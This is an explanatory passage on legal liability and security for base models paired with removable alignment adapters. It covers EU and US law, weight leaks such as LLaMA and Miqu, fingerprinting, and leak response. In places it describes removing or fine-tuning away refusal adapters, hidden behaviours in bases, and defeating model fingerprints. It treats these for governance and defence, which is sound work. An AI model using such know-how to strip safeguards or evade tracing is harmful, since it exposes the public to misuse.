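A private user who removes the adapter at home and uses the answers to hurt someone isn't a manufacturer, but the victim has an ordinary claim against the user for wrongdoing. The user may have no money, so the victim may also sue the firms. The directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability just because a third party contributed to the harm. But the victim must first show that the product was defective, and it is hard to argue that the public is entitled to expect software to withstand every deliberate misuse. The case for a defect is stronger if users could remove the adapter from a menu in an app for teenagers than if they had to use a command in a developer's tool.

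According to DataGuidance, a software update that substantially modifies a product counts as a new release. An assistant that C launched before 9 December 2026 could therefore come under the new rules when C installs version 2 of B's adapter.

### Fine-tuned models in California and New York

Two US states have passed laws on the most powerful models, and neither law would cover the running example. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which is about 16 times as much compute as A used.

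The California law counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer toward a model's total, so a firm can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. But the law's duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, computing power above the threshold on the model. If A had trained a base with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, B would create a new version of a frontier model by adding its adapter, but would not become a frontier developer.

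Who trains the adapter affects what the public learns about the assistant. California requires a frontier developer to publish a report before it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. If A trains the alignment adapter itself, it might have to report on the finished assistant. If B trains it independently, A reports on the base model and nobody has to report on the assistant. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but injured people cannot sue under the law.

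Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it places duties on the large developers that train frontier models, but it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. B would be outside this law as well.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone much further. It gave the original developer continuing responsibility for "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies with limited fine-tuning. The developer had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor these derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of helping to cause mass casualties or similarly severe harm. Responsibility passed to the fine-tuner only if the fine-tuning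 used at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations and cost over $10 million. That compute threshold is 30% of the bill's threshold for the original model, close to the fraction the European Commission chose a year later. B's adapter used about 1/70,000 as many operations as the fine-tuning threshold.

If the base was large enough for the bill to cover, A would have been responsible for it both with B's adapter and alone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be equally dangerous. Opponents in the open-weight community had complained that developers could not control what others did with a published model. SB 53 kept the focus on large models but dropped the developer's responsibility for derivatives.

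People in the United States who suffer harm mostly have to rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law. Since January 2026, a separate California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law covers all three firms, but a claimant still has to prove that a particular firm was at fault or supplied a defective product.

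### When the base comes from abroad

All this assumes that an injured person can sue A, which may often be unrealistic, as a 2026 investigation by the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees shows. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor. All three had built on Chinese open-weight models, which they used for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

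Airbnb's arrangement resembles C's. It ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handled about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none. A company running a model this way has nobody to call when the base misbehaves and no contract under which to recover its losses. An injured customer would almost certainly sue the American company.

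The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. If so, B can't assume that its adapter corrects everything in the base, because training an adapter to refuse harmful requests won't necessarily remove a hidden behaviour that B never saw. A base from any supplier, Chinese or not, could contain such behaviour. Three companies are a small sample, however, and the chairs were arguing for keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They warn that removing the models later would take years. A host that bids for such work should expect to have to replace a Chinese base, and therefore its alignment adapter and every task adapter.

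The committees found that much of this use is hard to track, and their recommendations include a section headed "Know What Is Running". C could use the hashes and records that B publishes to identify what any server is running. These would also stop C from describing a model as American just because an American firm made the adapter.

European law deals with distant suppliers more directly. If A is outside the EU and sells through an importer, an injured person can claim from the importer. Under the AI Act, if A has clearly excluded the EU from its release but C builds the base into a system for the EU, C becomes the model's provider and takes on A's duties as well as its own.

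### The case for holding the base supplier answerable

A knows that anyone can run its base without the adapter. It decides whether to publish the base, and only A can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. It is also easier to find than an anonymous user and more likely to have insurance. If A had to pay for some of the harm, it would have a financial reason to filter its data and to test the base without the adapter before release.

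New York's highest court has faced a similar question with safety guards on machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the court held that the manufacturer wasn't liable for the resulting injury. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it let a worker's claim go ahead over a forklift whose overhead guard was designed to come off. Training the refusals out of a finished assistant is like cutting through the gate, whereas an alignment adapter is much more like the forklift's guard, because its makers designed the product to run without it. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), about a meat grinder whose guard was missing, the court added that a manufacturer may have to warn users of the danger even when it isn't liable for the design.

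The comparison is limited because those workers were hurt by machines they were using, while the worst misuse of a model involves someone who means to hurt others. American courts also haven't settled whether a model is a product. A could add that it sold a component, and that the supplier of a sound component usually isn't liable for what a buyer builds with it.

The main objection is that this responsibility would have no clear limit. A base model can contribute to almost anything that people do with text, and A can't supervise people who have downloaded it. Suppliers who faced open-ended claims might stop publishing bases, including to the researchers who check them. Holding A responsible also does little good if a comparable base is already public, because the harm would probably have happened without A.

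### The case for holding whoever detached the adapter answerable

The person who removes the adapter makes the choice that leads most directly to the harm, and usually knows most about how they will use the resulting model. Holding that person responsible penalizes the misuse without penalizing honest publishers. It also gives hosts a strong reason to use servers that stop when the adapter is missing.

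Liability works well for C, which has a known name and address and keeps logs, but badly for a stranger with a downloaded copy, whom the victim may never identify and who may be unable to pay. The damages from a catastrophe would exceed what almost anyone could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit can't adequately deter one.

Detachment also doesn't apply when A publishes the base by itself, because someone who downloads only that file has removed nothing and may never have heard of B. A rule against detaching adapters would not cover this, the simplest way to get a model without refusals, but would cover a researcher who switches the adapter off for a test. Responsibility depends on whether someone offered or used the bare model in a dangerous way, not on whether an adapter was once attached.

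The better rule makes each firm responsible for the decisions it controls. C should be responsible for whatever its service runs, even if the adapter was left out by accident. A deliberate wrongdoer should be responsible for the harm they intended. A should be responsible for the condition of the base at release, which means testing it without the adapter, reporting the results honestly and filtering out the few subjects where misuse could kill many people. If A has done that, it shouldn't be liable for every fraud committed with its model. But if A released a base that it knew could help with a biological attack, and relied on B's removable adapter to prevent that, it should not be able to blame the person who left the adapter out.

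B should be responsible for whether its adapter performs as B's test results indicate. Current law does little to hold B even to that unless an individual is hurt and B acted commercially, so C needs a contract that does.

### Duties and evidence for each party

Some of these duties are already law, and others are precautions that would help a firm defend itself.

| Party | Duty | Evidence to keep |
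|---|---|---|
| A, base supplier | Document the base, publish a summary of its training data, test it without an adapter and warn about the results | Compute estimate, filtering decisions, bare-base tests, and the date and hash of each release |
| B, adapter publisher | Describe the adapter accurately, state that the pair is unsafe without it, and correct known faults | Training compute as a share of the base's, test results with the adapter on and off, signed versions, and fault notices with dates |
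| C, host | Keep the adapter on, tell users that they are talking to AI, and meet the provider's duties for any high-risk use it sells | Hashes of the files loaded at each start, results for every approved combination, logs, and agreements with A and B |
| Hospital or other business user | Keep to the intended use, oversee the system, and report serious incidents | C's instructions, names and training of the people in charge, and at least six months of logs for high-risk systems |
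| Publisher of a task adapter | Say which base and alignment adapter it tested with, and whether refusals weakened | Training-data summary and safety results before and after training |
| Anyone who offers the base without the adapter | Take on the duties of a host, and supply other safeguards suited to the use | Reason for leaving the adapter out, the replacement safeguards and their test results |

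## Responding when the base or the adapter leaks

The rules on responsibility assume that A and B know who has their files. Suppose A supplies its base and B its adapter only to licensed hosts, and one of the files then appears on a public forum. The consequences depend on which file leaked.

| What leaks | What the holder can do | What the owner has lost | Which safeguards survive |
|---|---|---|---|
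| Only the base | Run a capable model with no trained refusals, or train a new adapter for it | A loses control over who uses its base; B loses little | The gaps left by A's data filtering, and any fingerprint in the base |
| Only the adapter | Study B's changes, but run nothing without A's base | B loses exclusive use of its post-training, and perhaps some private training data | A's control of the base, and everything in C's service |
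| Both | Run the finished assistant, with or without its refusals | A and B both lose control of their work | Data filtering and fingerprints; the refusals last only while the holder keeps them |

### What each file can do without the other

A leaked base has most of the model's capability, because the knowledge from pretraining is in $W$. It lacks B's refusals, which are in a separate file, and C's filter and system prompt, which stay on C's server. The base may still refuse some requests, but not reliably. If A encrypted the base file, the thief also needs the key to use it.

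The adapter can't answer anything alone, because it calculates only a correction, $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$, from a signal $x$ that the base supplies. Another base of the same shape won't work in its place, because two independently trained models represent the same idea with different patterns of numbers. If the second model's signals are a scrambled version of the first's, $x' = Qx$, the adapter calculates $BAQx$ instead of $BAx$ and responds to the wrong patterns. The adapter may partly work on a close relative of A's base, such as the next version. *Trans-LoRA* (2024) describes a way to move an adapter's skill to a different base, but it uses the original base and adapter together as a teacher, so the holder would still need A's base.

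A leaked adapter can still do damage. If C trained its medical adapter on patient records, the adapter may have memorised some of them. Someone who later obtains the base can also test disguised requests on the two together in private before trying them on C's service.

If B has already published its adapter, a leak of the base alone gives the holder both files. This happened with LLaMA.

### LLaMA, March 2023

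On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, an anonymous user posted a torrent link for all four sizes of the model on the forum 4chan. LLaMA was a base model, so it had no trained refusals to remove. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest version on a laptop.

The leak also undid the purpose of the weight differences that research groups published to avoid passing on Meta's weights. Anyone could now do the addition:

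$$W_{\text{leaked LLaMA}} + (W_{\text{Vicuna}} - W_{\text{LLaMA}}) = W_{\text{Vicuna}}$$

LMSYS published Vicuna's weight difference on 3 April, a month after Meta's LLaMA weights leaked. The leaked weights were identical to the authorised ones, so people without Meta's approval could reconstruct Vicuna exactly from the first day. A leaked base makes every adapter for it usable without approval, including those released later. If the base leaks, the adapter's publisher therefore has to reconsider its own release plans, even if nobody has touched its systems.

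Meta tried to limit the spread with takedown requests, including a notice to GitHub dated 20 March about a repository that helped people download the weights (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories because Meta had alleged that most of the copies infringed as much as the original. Opponents drafted a counter-notice arguing that weights are the functional product of an algorithm, which copyright doesn't protect. Under GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy*, a valid counter-notice restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. A company in Meta's position then has to choose between letting the links return and risking a judgment that its weights have no copyright.

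Takedowns also had little effect on the torrent, which needs no central host. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta asking how it had assessed the risk of misuse before the release.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI, a subscription service for writing stories, launched an anime image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder broke into its code repositories, and the stolen files soon appeared on 4chan. They included the image model, its source code and several hypernetworks, small add-on networks that change a picture's style much as a task adapter changes a language model's answers.

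NovelAI had fine-tuned its model from Stable Diffusion, which was already public, so anyone with the leaked model could subtract Stable Diffusion from it to isolate NovelAI's changes. Users merged the leaked model into other anime models, which spread its influence far beyond the original files. Within days, the developer of a popular free interface added support for hypernetworks, then faced accusations of copying NovelAI's code, which the developer denied.

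Eight weeks after the theft, NovelAI's owner, Anlatan, was still trying to get copies taken down. Its notice, which GitHub published on 30 November (Anlatan, 2022), asked for the removal of one repository and 23 copies of it, and complained that the same user had distributed its model and code before. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* also lists a NovelAI complaint from 22 November. NovelAI stayed in business and later released better models, which probably limited its loss more than the notices did.

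### Miqu, January 2024

Around 28 January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it suspected it came from the French company Mistral AI because its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. It was an older model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2, and the leaked copy was quantized and watermarked.

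Mensch suggested on the Hugging Face page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, and didn't demand that the weights be removed. Supplying only a low-precision copy didn't prevent reuse, because users converted the weights back to 16 bits, then fine-tuned them and merged them with other models.

Miqu already had its post-training in the weights, like C's merged checkpoint, so the leak exposed both parts. It also came from a customer, which means A and B could both have excellent security and still have their work leaked by an employee of C.

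### The Fireworks AI breaches and the Mythos access

Fireworks AI runs models for other companies, as C does. On 6 October 2026 it found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, Fireworks reported no evidence of access to customers' models (David, *Fireworks AI Breach*, 2026). In an update on 9 November, it reported that the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). A second breach had occurred on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

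"Incomplete" weights could be pieces of a file or a model still in training, and in either case they could belong to a full model or an adapter. The difference between a full model and an adapter matters because an intruder who copies 1 GB gets less than 1% of A's base but could get all of B's adapter, which is at most half that size.

The best-documented harm came from stolen credentials rather than stolen weights. The coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to some stored data, which contained further credentials. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 29 October attackers used one of those credentials to place a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours and exposed up to 5,000 developers. An intruder with B's publishing credentials could similarly replace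 the alignment adapter with a tampered copy, which might do more harm than stealing it.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes a few people in a private chat group using the model without permission in April 2026, reportedly through an outside vendor's systems. Despite its headline, the article doesn't report that anyone copied the weights. Anthropic could end such access by closing the route, and until then its own servers controlled how the model ran. A stolen password for C's service would have similarly limited consequences, provided that C doesn't let customers select the base without the adapter.

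### Whether A can call its base safe as shipped

A could argue that it supplied the base only for use with B's adapter and that a thief broke this arrangement. In Europe, A also has a defence to a product liability claim because it never placed the thief's copy on the market. American courts are often reluctant to hold a company liable for a stranger's crime.

The reply is that the thief didn't alter the base. It is exactly the file A made, and A knew it had no trained refusals. If the pair was safe only because of B's adapter, A can't honestly call the base alone safe. A victim could also accuse A of careless storage, whether or not the base was defective. A's defence is much stronger if A tested the bare base, filtered the worst material out of the training data and guarded the file in proportion to what the tests found.

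### Whether separate storage demands more care

A thief who steals a merged checkpoint still has to remove its trained refusals, but a bare base has none to remove. This suggests that a base stored separately should be protected better than a merged checkpoint. A critic could reply that the difference would hardly matter to a capable thief, since six training steps were enough to undo most of Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals.

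That reply leaves out the people who later download the stolen file. Many of them will run it as they find it, and some will be teenagers. The extra care also takes little effort. If C offers only one assistant, it can keep just the merged checkpoint on its servers and leave the bare base with A. Because A's base is private, someone who stole the checkpoint couldn't separate the adapter from the base.

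Storing the base and the adapter separately doesn't force a thief to steal both, because the base works without the adapter. A thief would need both only if the base were locked, as in the design by Ahn and colleagues, and even then further training can repair much of the damage that locking does to the base.

### Whether a licence binds someone who downloads a leaked copy

A would argue that its licence covers every copy, but the downloader would reply that they never agreed to it, so a contract claim would probably fail. The outcome of a copyright claim is uncertain because courts haven't settled whether copyright protects weights.

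A can also use trade secret law, which can apply to people who acquire a secret when they know, or should know, that someone obtained it improperly. A has to show that the weights are valuable because they are secret and that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret, but it doesn't have to show that they are creative. A could therefore lose its claim if its security was poor. The claim also weakens as copies spread, because information that everyone can download is no longer secret, so A has to act within days. Its best target is the host that leaked the base, because that host signed a contract. A warning letter may be enough to stop other businesses, since few companies with lawyers will build a product on stolen weights.

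### Fingerprints in the base and in the adapter

To enforce any of these rights, A has to show that a suspect model is its own. It can use a fingerprint, which is a feature of a model's weights or answers that identifies the model. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, and owners deliberately add others, which are usually called watermarks.

The two files don't protect an added mark $F$ equally well. If A puts it in the base, it remains when someone drops the adapter. If B puts it in the adapter, it disappears with the adapter:

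$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mark in the base:}\quad & (W + F) + \Delta_{\text{align}} \;\rightarrow\; W + F \\
\text{mark in the adapter:}\quad & W + (\Delta_{\text{align}} + F) \;\rightarrow\; W
\end{aligned}$$

B's mark can still show that somebody is using its adapter without permission, but it can't trace a bare base.

If A can get hold of the suspicious file, it hardly needs an added mark. It can measure how closely the two sets of weights point in the same direction:

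$$\cos(W, W') = \frac{\langle W, W' \rangle}{\lVert W \rVert_F \, \lVert W' \rVert_F}$$

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If fine-tuning has changed a matrix by 1% of its size in an unrelated direction, the cosine is about 0.99995, whereas for two independently trained matrices it is normally close to 0. A thief could disguise the file by reordering the network's internal units, which moves the numbers without changing the network's answers. *HuRef*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), avoids this problem by comparing combinations of weights that such reordering doesn't change.

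More often the suspect model runs behind someone else's service, and A can only send it prompts. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, trained 11 models to give a fixed reply to secret prompts, and the replies survived extensive fine-tuning. Cong, Ran and colleagues (2024), in *Have You Merged My Model?*, ran a harder test by merging marked models with others. Fingerprints of this kind survived, but a watermark in the finer digits of the weights did not. *MergePrint* (2024) trains the fingerprint against a simulated merge so that it lasts even when the marked model contributes only a small part of the blend.

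A doesn't need every secret prompt to survive. Suppose it planted 20, an unrelated model has a 1% chance of giving the right reply to each, and fine-tuning has erased half of them. The chance that an unrelated model would match ten or more is roughly

$$\binom{20}{10} \times 0.01^{10} \approx 2 \times 10^{-15}$$

This assumes that the replies are independent of one another, so A should choose prompts that have nothing in common.

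The tests involved ordinary fine-tuning and merging, which are less likely to defeat a fingerprint than a thief's deliberate attempts to avoid detection. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. So although a match is strong evidence that a model came from A's base, the absence of a match proves little.

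None of this reveals who leaked the file unless each host's copy carried a different mark. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 24,576 fingerprints were added to Llama 3.1 8B without harming its performance, and that they persisted after further training. That is enough for 1,000 hosts to get about 24 each. But every marked copy of A's base has a different hash, so B would have to sign a separate statement for each host. B should also check that its adapter doesn't erase the marks or behave differently because of them.

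### Keeping the weights from leaking

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), is the standard reference on prevention. It describes 38 kinds of attack and five levels of security, from level 1, which stops amateurs, to level 5, which stops the most capable states. Level 3 is a sensible target for A and C because it is meant to withstand criminal groups and insiders, which is what the Fireworks and miqu incidents involved. Nevo and colleagues didn't think any company could reach level 5 without new research and government help.

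Two of their main recommendations are to keep fewer copies of the weights and to let fewer people reach them. Separately licensed parts make both harder, because A, B, C and perhaps several task-adapter publishers all need the base. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

$$1 - 0.99^{4} \approx 4\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

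for 4 and 20 organisations. A can reduce this by letting adapter publishers train on A's own machines, so that only the finished adapter leaves.

A newer measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for its more capable models. They suit a service like C's because text takes up so little space. At the speed measured in the Punica test, an eight-GPU server produces only about 0.15 GB of answers a day. If C capped outgoing data at 1 GB a day, copying the 140 GB base would take 140 days, and a 4-bit copy would take 35. B's adapter would take less than 10 hours, so C needs tight access controls and alerts to protect it.

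Alerts can fail too. David reports that the attacker read Uber's driver data with Fireworks' valid credentials and that Uber's alerts never went off. David recommends restricting each vendor's key to particular data and network addresses, and practising how to cut a vendor off quickly.

### What to do after a leak, in order

A and B first have to establish which part leaked. File size distinguishes an adapter from a base, but not A's base from C's merged checkpoint. If the file's hash isn't on record, A can subtract its base from the leaked copy. A difference of zero means the bare base leaked, and a rank-16 difference that matches B's adapter means the merged pair did. The cause may be a mistake rather than a theft. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed about 500,000 lines of source code by including a debugging file in a software update, and people had copied the code across GitHub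 within hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). B could just as easily expose A's base by uploading a merged checkpoint instead of the adapter. Until the logs are clear, both firms should plan for the worse case, since Fireworks took a month to find that its first assessment was too optimistic.

During the investigation, A should test the base alone and with an adapter that never refuses, or repeat old tests with newer methods. If similar models are already public, the leak adds little danger and A's loss is mainly commercial. If the base can give serious help with a biological attack, A has to tell the authorities immediately.

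A and B should then notify the other parties without waiting for complete answers. Fireworks' customers heard about its breaches at very different times. Uber learned on 9 October, three days after the first discovery, and cut its data connections that day. Notion heard on 2 November and disconnected its systems, then learned on 6 November that intruders might have reached its customers' data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, a first report is due within five days of a serious security breach, including theft of the weights, if the model poses systemic risk. European privacy law normally allows 72 hours if personal data is involved. Takedown requests should go out at the same time and list every copy that A can find.

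The next step is to replace the keys and then the adapters, because an intruder who still has B's publishing credentials could tamper with the new adapter. If B's signing key may have leaked, B has to withdraw it, sign every supported version with a new one and send hosts the new public key by a separate route. C should check that its stored files still match their hashes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced credentials and checked public models for tampering after an intrusion in July. A new adapter makes rehearsed attacks on C's service less reliable, but it doesn't change the leaked base.

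Finally, A and B should correct what they have published about safety. If B's record gives a harmful-answer rate of 1% for the base and adapter together, B should add the rate for the base alone, because strangers can now run it without the adapter. A has to withdraw any claim that only approved hosts can use the base. Any risk assessment that relied on B's adapter being present needs to be redone before A releases the next version.
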